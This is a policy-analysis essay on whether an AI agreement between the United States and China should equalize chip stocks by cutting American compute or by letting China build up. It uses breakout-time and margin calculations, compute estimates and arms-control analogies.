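# Leveling down or leveling up to equal breakout capacity in AI agreements

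## Breakout, parity and the two ways to reach it

The United States has several times as many AI chips (the specialized processors used to train and run AI models) as China. If the two states agreed to the same limits on AI development and both later broke them, the United States would probably reach the forbidden result first, and China would know this when it signed. Negotiators could close the gap by cutting the American stock of chips to the Chinese level (*leveling down*) or by letting China build up to an agreed level at or near the American one (*leveling up*). Both routes end in parity, but leveling down leaves much less computing power in the world and requires the United States to give up chips that leveling up would let it keep. Few writers have compared the two directly, so a comparison has to rest largely on inference from work on AI agreements and the history of arms control.

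### Why an agreement would count chips

Progress in AI depends on chips, algorithms and the people who improve them, but only the chips are easy to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases verification on chips because they are expensive and specialized, frontier AI development takes thousands of them, and few companies make them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

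Algorithms have none of these properties. An engineer can copy one in seconds, and an inspector who finds a copy learns nothing about how many others exist. Scher and colleagues therefore handle algorithms separately, through legal bans on some kinds of research. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and hearing from whistleblowers.

Chips differ widely in computing power, so counting them requires a common unit, usually the *H100-equivalent*, or H100e. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

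The unit is convenient but crude because it ignores memory, software and the links between chips, as Epoch AI cautions in a September 2026 report on the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as much arithmetic as an H100 but exchanges data with its memory about as fast, so it is worth half an H100 for some jobs and nearly a whole one for others. Growth rates also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the past year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6 times, and growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times. Two states with equal stocks in H100e might therefore have similar capacity to train new models but very different capacity to run them.

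### Breakout time, detection time and margin

A *breakout* occurs when a party to an agreement, secretly or openly, stops complying and begins the AI development that the agreement forbids. *Breakout capacity* is the resources the party could immediately use for that development, mainly chips but also algorithms, staff and electric power. It includes chips in lawful use, because a data center that runs AI models for customers this week can train a new model next week unless something physically prevents it.

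*Breakout time* runs from the start of the breakout to the forbidden result. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium stock to lengthen that time from two or three months to about a year. Chips take the place of centrifuges in an AI agreement, but the end point is much less certain. Physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

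A long breakout time helps only if the other party uses it to detect the breakout and respond. *Detection time* is the time from the start of a breakout until the other party recognizes it. That party then needs time to respond, whether by sanctions, sabotage or a breakout of its own. The *margin* is breakout time minus the time needed for detection and response, and if it is negative, the response comes too late. For example, if a breakout takes nine months and the other party needs seven to detect it and respond, the margin is two months.

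In a secret breakout, a state has to rely mainly on its *hidden remainder*, the chips it holds but has not declared. In an open breakout, it expels the inspectors and is detected almost immediately, but it can use its whole *chip stock*, every AI chip it can command, declared or not, for the forbidden work. A *common cap* sets the same limit on both parties' chip stocks. Setting the cap near the stock of the *follower*, the state with fewer chips when the agreement starts, is leveling down, and setting it near the stock of the *leader*, the state with more, is leveling up.

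States with equal chips can have different breakout times, because a state with an *algorithmic lead* needs less computing for the same result. If the leader stops and the follower keeps working, the follower draws level after its *catch-up time*. Scher and colleagues estimate this time at around six months for the nearest Chinese company if the United States paused alone.

### How large the gap is

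Published estimates put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about three quarters, but differ more on China's. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on data from Epoch and the Federal Reserve, shows 75% for the United States and 15% for China. For a newer estimate, released in October 2026, Epoch's researchers used customs records to trace where chips had gone. They found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). The American stock is therefore five times the Chinese one on MUFG's figures and about seven times on Epoch's.

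Some of the difference comes from incomplete data. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. Undercounting would lower China's share, yet the chart built partly on such data shows the higher Chinese share. Timing may explain some of this, because the Federal Reserve's Chinese data stop in July 2025 and American companies have bought heavily since 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

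Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch's researchers estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Their median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese AI computing, which implies a total Chinese stock of about 2 million H100e. The Decoder reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, so China's share is about 13% with the smuggled chips and 9% without them. At the top of the smuggling range, China's share approaches a fifth and the American lead shrinks to a little under four to one. These calculations are rough and the underlying figures have wide error bars, but they show that smuggled chips alone could explain most of the difference between the published shares. Smuggled chips would also be obvious candidates for any stock China kept hidden under an agreement. Some of the evidence for smuggling is indirect.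 For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Analysts also disagree about whose chips to count. Epoch's ownership data assign each chip to the company that owns it, wherever it is located, and exclude smuggled chips. They also exclude the foreign cloud computing that Chinese companies rent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A treaty would have to specify how to count an American company's data center in the Persian Gulf, or chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents and can use only while the host permits it. China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures in gigawatts, and arrives at about 11% for China. Less efficient chips draw more power for each operation, so measuring in gigawatts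 gives a larger share to the side that owns more of them.

Governments may know more than these public sources show. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government keeps a credible secret estimate, and argues that without one it cannot tell how its existing chip policies are being evaded.

New production is far more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch's report on Huawei estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, against 5.9 million from Nvidia, worth 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. Nvidia is only part of the American side. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the year. (Much of this American supply depends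 on Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading chips.)

Huawei's immediate constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. It has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch's analysts expect the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

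The United States has roughly 11 million H100e, or 72 percent of 15 million. Leveling down to the Chinese stock of about 2 million would mean giving up more than four fifths of American AI computing. To level up, China would need some 9 million more H100e, which would take Huawei about ten years at its 2026 rate, even if the United States added nothing. A buildup within a few years would therefore need foreign chips, and the United States has a large say over their sale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

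Figures for installed capacity also go out of date quickly. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 exceeds all the capacity installed worldwide at the start of that year, and new capacity has been doubling every nine months. The absolute gap will probably be much larger by the time negotiations begin.

### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but they are not discussing leveling down or leveling up. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced in a fact sheet a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it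 was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) states that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development.

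Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which was the meeting's most specific result (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both men favored at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

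In press accounts of the fact sheet, the speech and the Shenzhen meeting, neither side promises to limit its chips or its AI development. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes still open. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. An agreement with a common cap is thus hypothetical, and the most detailed versions of it come from outside government.

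### Two proposals for an agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI systems much more capable than people. Under their draft agreement, published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

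The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides audit. AI development continues under a shared ceiling on capability, pauses in the mid-2030s when systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and resumes once researchers have worked out how to make more powerful systems safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

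The main provisions of the MIRI draft do not require equal chip stocks. The training thresholds and the 16-chip rule apply to everyone equally, but they restrict what a state may do with its chips and where it may keep them. A state could obey both while holding five times as many chips as its rival. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, but that loss would come from halting the race and need not involve equalizing hardware.

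Plan A comes closer to aiming for parity. Alexander writes that China, which believes it is losing, would gain from an "enforced tie", and in the scenario both countries raise the capability ceiling at the same rate and at the same time. This equalizes the level of the AI systems they may build. Alexander's summary contains no equal limit on chip stocks, though it does treat unequal growth as a danger. In its example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, so the United States pulls about nine times further ahead in ten years and could crush its rival. To prevent this, the plan confines AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties monitor.

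Both proposals set equal central rules but may leave the two sides with unequal chip stocks. This may matter little while the agreement holds, because inspectors can see what the chips are doing. If the agreement collapses, the leader can put several times as much computing power into a breakout as the other side from the first day, even though their permitted AI systems were equally capable until then.

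## What has to be equal

A common cap makes chip stocks equal, but governments care about stocks mainly because of what the other side could do with them. Each would want to know whether the other could complete a breakout before anyone could stop it. That depends on algorithms, inspection and factories as well as chips, so parity could mean equal chip stocks, equal breakout times, equal margins for stopping a breakout, or an equal ability to rebuild after the agreement ends.

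### Four meanings of parity

Two states with equal stocks of compute can still have unequal breakout capacity. Suppose an agreement has capped both at 2 million H100e. The leader has better algorithms and could finish the forbidden project in three months, while the follower would need six. Each side takes four months to detect the other's breakout and respond, so the follower would respond a month too late and the leader would have two months to spare. The leader also controls the best chip factories, so it could expand its stock much faster if the agreement ended.

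Negotiators could equalize breakout times at six months by cutting the leader to 1 million H100e, but the margins might still differ. If the leader's companies and press are relatively open, the follower might detect and answer a breakout in three months, while the leader needs five months to detect and answer one by the follower. The follower then has a margin of three months, and the leader has a margin of one month.

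Negotiators could equalize the margins by letting the leader keep 1.5 million H100e. Its breakout would then take four months, and both sides would have a margin of one month, although their chip stocks and breakout times would now be unequal. Stricter inspection of one side can have a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, China verifies that American development is moving slowly, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States.

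Two states can be equally able to rebuild while differing in every other way. If they had the same factories, power supply and engineers, they would add chips at the same rate after an agreement ended, even if one started with 10 million H100e and the other with 1.5 million.

The agreement protects both sides only if both margins are positive, whether or not they are equal. Equality in any of these senses does not guarantee that. If both margins are minus three months, the two states have parity, but each could finish a breakout before the other responded.

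### A worked example

In this invented example, the leader has 10 million H100e and the follower has 1.5 million. The forbidden project needs 12 million chip-months, the work of 12 million H100s for one month. For now, assume that both states have equally good algorithms, can use every chip they have and add no more during the breakout. Breakout time is then the size of the project divided by the chip stock, which gives 1.2 months for the leader and 8 for the follower. Detection and response together take 4 months on either side.

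| Arrangement | Chip stocks (millions of H100e) | Breakout time (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Leader 10, follower 1.5 | Leader's 1.2, follower's 8 | −2.8 against the leader, +4 against the follower |
| Leveling up | 10 each | 1.2 each | −2.8 each |
| Common cap of 4 million | 4 each | 3 each | −1 each |
| Leveling down | 1.5 each | 8 each | +4 each |

All three caps produce parity, but only leveling down leaves a positive margin. Leveling up gives the follower the same short breakout time as the leader without slowing the leader, so the leader loses its four-month margin and the follower gains no extra time to respond.

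The margin is zero when the common cap equals the size of the project divided by the time for detection and response. In this example, that is 12 million divided by 4, or 3 million H100e. Any lower common cap leaves some margin, so the follower could almost double its stock, provided the leader gave up a little over 70% of its own.

The break-even cap is very sensitive to response time. If governments spend two more months deciding what to do, the cap falls from 3 million to 2 million. Research on verification often leaves out the response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, treats detection as the end point and does not specify what response would follow or what would make that response a deterrent.

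The size of the project is even harder to estimate. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that no mature science exists for predicting AI progress, so AI inspectors, unlike nuclear inspectors, could not base the frequency of their visits on breakout time. If the project in the example actually needed 6 million chip-months, even leveling down would leave no margin. If it needed 24 million, a common cap just under 6 million would be low enough.

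### If the leader has better algorithms

Suppose next that the leader's algorithms need half as much computing, so its project takes 6 million chip-months. With 1.5 million H100e each, the leader needs four months and the follower eight. The follower's margin falls to zero, while the leader's stays at four months. Equalizing breakout times would require a lower cap for the leader, for example 750,000 H100e compared with 1.5 million for the follower. The leader, which began with almost seven times as many chips as the follower, would have to end with half as many, and its government would find that very hard to defend at home.

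No one seems to have directly measured the real American algorithmic lead, so its size has to be inferred from comparisons between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Proprietary methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

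These differences do not give one country a lead. The major developers include both American and Chinese companies, and efficiency varied widely even within one company. After adjusting for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. A country breaking out of an agreement would try to build frontier models, and the study's results suggest that chips matter most for those. But the researchers could study only released models, and their data end in early 2025.

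Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that neither country has much of an algorithmic advantage, because each soon learns or steals most of the other's advances. It finds no good evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. This is a commentator's judgment, but it fits the finding that scale explains most of the difference at the frontier.

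Another approach is to convert a lead in time into a computing factor. If algorithmic progress divides the computing needed for a given result by *r* each year, a lead of *m* months is equivalent to having *r*^(*m*/12) times as much computing. This conversion is difficult because estimates of *r* vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3 for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) and of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range from 3 to 60.

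Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is a rough starting point. If the whole six months were an algorithmic lead, it would be worth a factor of 1.7 when *r* is 3, 3.2 when it is 10 and 7.7 when it is 60. In the worked example, leveling down would then give the leader a breakout time of 4.6, 2.5 or 1 month, and only the first is longer than the four months needed for detection and response. The larger factors are probably too high, because part of the American companies' lead comes from having more chips.

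A lead in algorithms may also be short-lived. Researchers publish methods and change employers, and a company can train its model on the outputs of a rival's, a technique called distillation. Three major American developers have reported distillation attacks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A chip cap does not prevent such copying. An agreement that halted research on both sides might even preserve a lead that would otherwise have faded, because the follower could no longer do the research needed to catch up.

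If research continues, the two states can remain equal while both lose their margin. Suppose both have 1.5 million H100e and equally good algorithms, and that algorithmic progress continues at a factor of 3 a year. In a year, the compute needed for the project falls from 12 million chip-months to 4 million, and each side's breakout time falls from 8 months to 2.7. The four-month margin disappears in less than eight months, or in less than four if progress is a factor of 10 a year. *The Closing Window* identifies the same problem for limits on training: governments would have to keep lowering them, and small clusters that nobody monitors would eventually be enough. The research bans that Scher and colleagues propose would address this.

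### If more chips bring smaller gains in research

The worked example assumes that twice as many chips finish the project in half the time. This is a reasonable approximation for a large training run when the developers already know the method. If they still have to discover it, progress may depend less on chips, because people need time to think of experiments and interpret the results.

Economists describe this relationship with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in research speed when computing power changes by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means speed is proportional to computing power, while 0.5 means speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research only twice as fast.

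If research speed grows with the square root of computing, leveling down adds much less time. Cutting the leader from 10 million to 1.5 million H100e divides its computing by 6.7 but its research speed by only about 2.6. Its breakout time rises from 1.2 months to about 3.1, and the margin is again negative, at -0.9 months. Both states would have to go down to 900,000 H100e, well below the follower's original stock, to reach a breakout time of four months. At a cap of 1.5 million, the elasticity would have to be at least 0.63 for the response to arrive in time.

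This calculation takes the leader's 1.2 months as given. If negotiators instead started from the estimate that a state with 1.5 million H100e needs 8 months, leveling down would still give both sides 8 months, but with square-root returns a state with 10 million would need 3.1 months. Whether diminishing returns weaken the case for leveling down therefore depends partly on which breakout time the negotiators know better.

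#### Evidence on the elasticity

Many models of AI progress assume an elasticity without estimating it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic efficiency *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

where *E* is the computing used for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ is the elasticity. Human labor does not appear in the equation, on the assumption that computing is the main bottleneck. The square root corresponds to λ = 0.5, the value that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes in his model of an agreement to pause AI development.

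The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also starts from an elasticity of 0.5, but lets it rise as computing becomes scarce compared with labor. With its main parameters, cutting computing by a factor of 6.7 with the same researchers slows research about 2.8 times. The leader's breakout time would then be 3.4 months, slightly longer than with a fixed square root but still too short.

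Spending by AI companies provides some indirect evidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to minimize costs, the elasticity of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing made up the other two thirds, its elasticity would be about 0.67, and the leader's breakout time under leveling down would be a little over four months, almost exactly the time needed to respond. However, the rule applies to small changes around a company's current mix of inputs, and a cut of 85% is large. Extra research effort may also bring less than proportional progress.

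The effect of a cut that large depends heavily on whether researchers can substitute for chips. If they can, a state under a cap could hire more people, design experiments more carefully and lose little speed. Otherwise, the number of experiments limits progress, and leveling down is more effective.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that people and computing can readily replace each other. When they accounted for experiments needing more computing as the largest models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero,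 which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

The data don't show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024: 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They describe the evidence on substitution as inconclusive.

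*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing behind each. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. A state with 1.5 million H100e could run almost 190,000 groups of that size at once, so leveling down to such a stock would hardly restrict this kind of research. The hardware used for innovations was roughly doubling each year, but if that continued, the median innovation would still use only about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

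Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failures and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works in larger models. His list also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list probably understates how much computing the developers used, although he notes that researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully.

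A method that a small laboratory can discover may need a large data center to produce much benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that innovations with the same benefit at every scale account for only about 10% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates a combined gain of about 3.5 times from three methods that work at any scale, compared with 10 to 50 times or more from methods that depend on large amounts of computing. Leveling down might therefore reduce the gains from new methods even if researchers remain free to invent them. It could also shrink the leader's algorithmic lead, if that lead consists largely of methods that work best on very large clusters.

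Automation could make research depend more on chips, because AI systems would need them to do the work. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the amount of AI labor depends on how many copies of the system the available chips can run. If AI systems did all the research, cutting chips by 85% would cut both the experiments and the number of AI workers by 85%. Research might then slow almost in proportion, bringing the leader's breakout time closer to the original 8 months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so evidence from 2024 and earlier may already understate the importance of chips.

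Returns to training may also diminish. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one that always spends $1,000. The gap in training loss, a measure of prediction error, first widens and then narrows as extra computing brings smaller improvements. Over a long enough period, a smaller chip stock might therefore become less of a handicap. But a small difference in training loss can matter if it separates a dangerous system from a safe one.

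### What a chip count misses

Chip factories could undo leveling down within months. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is almost 2 million H100e a month. If the leader in the worked example had 1.5 million H100e and received new chips at that rate from the first day of a breakout, it would finish in just under three months instead of eight. The follower, with Huawei's estimated output of about 73,000 H100e a month, would still need almost seven months. This is a worst case for the follower, since it assumes that the factories run at full speed, every chip goes straight into the project and Taiwan keeps supplying chips. Still, equal stocks would not produce equal breakout times unless the agreement also restricted new production.

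Factories matter even more for rebuilding. If an agreement held both sides to 1.5 million H100e and then ended, at these rates the leader would have about 13 million six months later and the follower just under 2 million. This gap could narrow if the agreement lasted decades. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China is pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips and data centers to models and applications. An agreement that limited stocks but allowed work on chipmaking would give China time to catch up in factories.

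Electric power limits how quickly either side can use additional chips. At the current world average of about 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, leveling the follower up from 1.5 million to 10 million H100e would take almost 6 more gigawatts, and more than that if its chips were less efficient. Under leveling down, a leader that removes chips but keeps the buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can put replacements to work much sooner than a state that has to build that infrastructure.

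The distribution of chips within a country also affects breakout capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (These are chip counts, so they understate the American advantage in computing power.) The paper argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the leading American ones. By the same reasoning, 1.5 million H100e under one command would be more useful in a breakout than 1.5 million spread among competing companies. A government could take over the companies' chips, but moving customers off them and connecting the data centers would use up some of its breakout time.

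Skilled staff are harder to limit than chips and take longer to replace. A state that allows its researchers to keep working on permitted AI systems would start a breakout with experienced teams in place, while a state that closes its laboratories would have to reassemble its teams. How much this matters depends again on whether researchers can substitute for computing power. If Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate is right, a state with more researchers could make up for having fewer chips.

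A stolen model could shorten a breakout even more than a stolen method. A state that obtained a forbidden model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) could skip the training and would need only enough chips to run the model, so the estimate of 12 million chip-months would no longer apply. Each state therefore has an interest in how well the other protects any dangerous models that exist before the agreement begins.

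Chips rented abroad would be more useful to a country in a secret breakout than in an open one. The country could use them in secret for as long as the owner did not know what they were being used for. In an open breakout, the owner or the host government could cut off access within hours. A treaty that counted rented chips in full would therefore overstate what the country could use after an open break, while a treaty that ignored them would understate its capacity to cheat in secret.

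## How the total amount of computing affects risk

In the worked example, leveling down leaves the two states with 3 million H100e between them, and leveling up leaves them with 20 million. The case for the lower total is that more chips shorten every party's breakout time, speed up any race that follows a collapse of the agreement, let more programs build dangerous systems, and leave more to steal or divert. But chips are also useful, including for research on making AI safe.

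### Shorter breakouts

The example's breakout times, 1.2 months with 10 million H100e and 8 months with 1.5 million, assume that research speed is proportional to computing. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes progress about five times as fast, an elasticity of 0.7, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Cutting the leader from 10 million to 1.5 million H100e would then slow it by a factor of 3.8 and lengthen its breakout from 1.2 months to 4.5. That is half a month longer than the other side needs to respond, so the claim narrowly holds on this estimate.

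Breakout time depends on how many chips one party can bring together, and the world total is only a guide to that. If twenty states held 1 million H100e each, the total would still be 20 million, but each state would need a year to finish the project. With two parties under a common cap, the total and each side's stock rise together, so the distinction matters only if other countries build up too.

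Some proposals would reduce computing far below the follower's stock. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain, after which a state might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout. They chose a more permissive agreement because it would be easier to adopt and would preserve the use of current AI models. Their agreement relies on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

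### A faster race after a collapse

Kokotajlo worries about chips that accumulate while an agreement holds. In a 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he described two states that stop just before building AI systems able to improve themselves, but keep adding data centers. If the agreement later broke down, they would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing as they would otherwise have had, and everything would happen faster.

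Forethought calls this accumulated computing "dry tinder" and uses Plan A's figures to estimate how much it would speed up an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors). In Plan A, the world's computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

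*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the Plan A team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of nearly 7% a year.

Forethought's figures mainly support an argument against a cap that rises with production. In the worked example, the leader has 10 million H100e both before the agreement and under leveling up, so if the agreement collapsed, its chips would let it race no faster than it could have at the start. Only the follower would be faster. Leveling down would slow both states, but the leader could rebuild its stock within months unless the agreement also limited chip factories.

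Chips may also accumulate more slowly than they do in Plan A. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time needed to build more. On current trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

A low total amount of computing might not keep a race slow, either. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI systems automate AI research, feedback between better software and faster research could overcome diminishing returns. If so, progress could become dangerously fast even with 3 million H100e. The states might also have accumulated forbidden algorithms. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods and governments decide which are too dangerous to use,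 so a state that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

The harm from the extra chips therefore depends on what would have happened without them. Forethought argues that a faster race adds little risk if AI was almost certain to escape human control anyway. But if a shortage of computing would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could cause an intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have occurred.

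### More programs, each with its own accidents

Suppose a program is dangerous if it can finish the example's project within a year, which takes 1 million H100e. A world total of 20 million H100e could support twenty such programs, and 3 million could support three. The actual number of programs would depend on who controlled the chips, since governments could confine them to a few licensed companies. Leveling down would not reduce the number of capable states, because each side would still have 1.5 million H100e, which is enough for one program but leaves little room for a second.

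Continued research would shrink this advantage, just as it shrinks margins. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, 3 million H100e could support twenty programs after about 21 months.

Each additional program is another chance for an accident, such as losing control of a dangerous system. If two programs have accident risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance of at least one accident is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both)

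If the accidents are independent, P(both) is *p*₁ × *p*₂. Two programs with a 10% risk each have a 19% combined risk of at least one accident, almost twice the risk of one program. Small risks also add up when there are many programs. If each program has a 1% risk, the combined risk is 3% for three programs and 18% for twenty.

In AI development, the risks are probably not independent. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in one program's safety techniques may well exist in the other's. Suppose each program still has a 10% risk of an accident, but if one has an accident, the other has a 55% chance of having one too. The chance that both have accidents is then 5.5%, and the chance that at least one does is 14.5%. If the two programs always failed together, the second would add no risk, and the combined risk would be 10%.

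A second program can change the risk of the first. If the two shared their safety research and this lowered each one's risk from 10% to 5%, their combined risk (assuming independence) would be 9.75%, slightly less than the 10% risk of a single program working alone. If they competed and cut corners on safety, the combined risk could be well above the 19% for two independent programs with a 10% risk each.

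### More to steal or divert

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing. That would be 100,000 H100e if the world had 20 million, but only 15,000 if it had 3 million. The project in the worked example would take ten years with 100,000 H100e and 67 years with 15,000.

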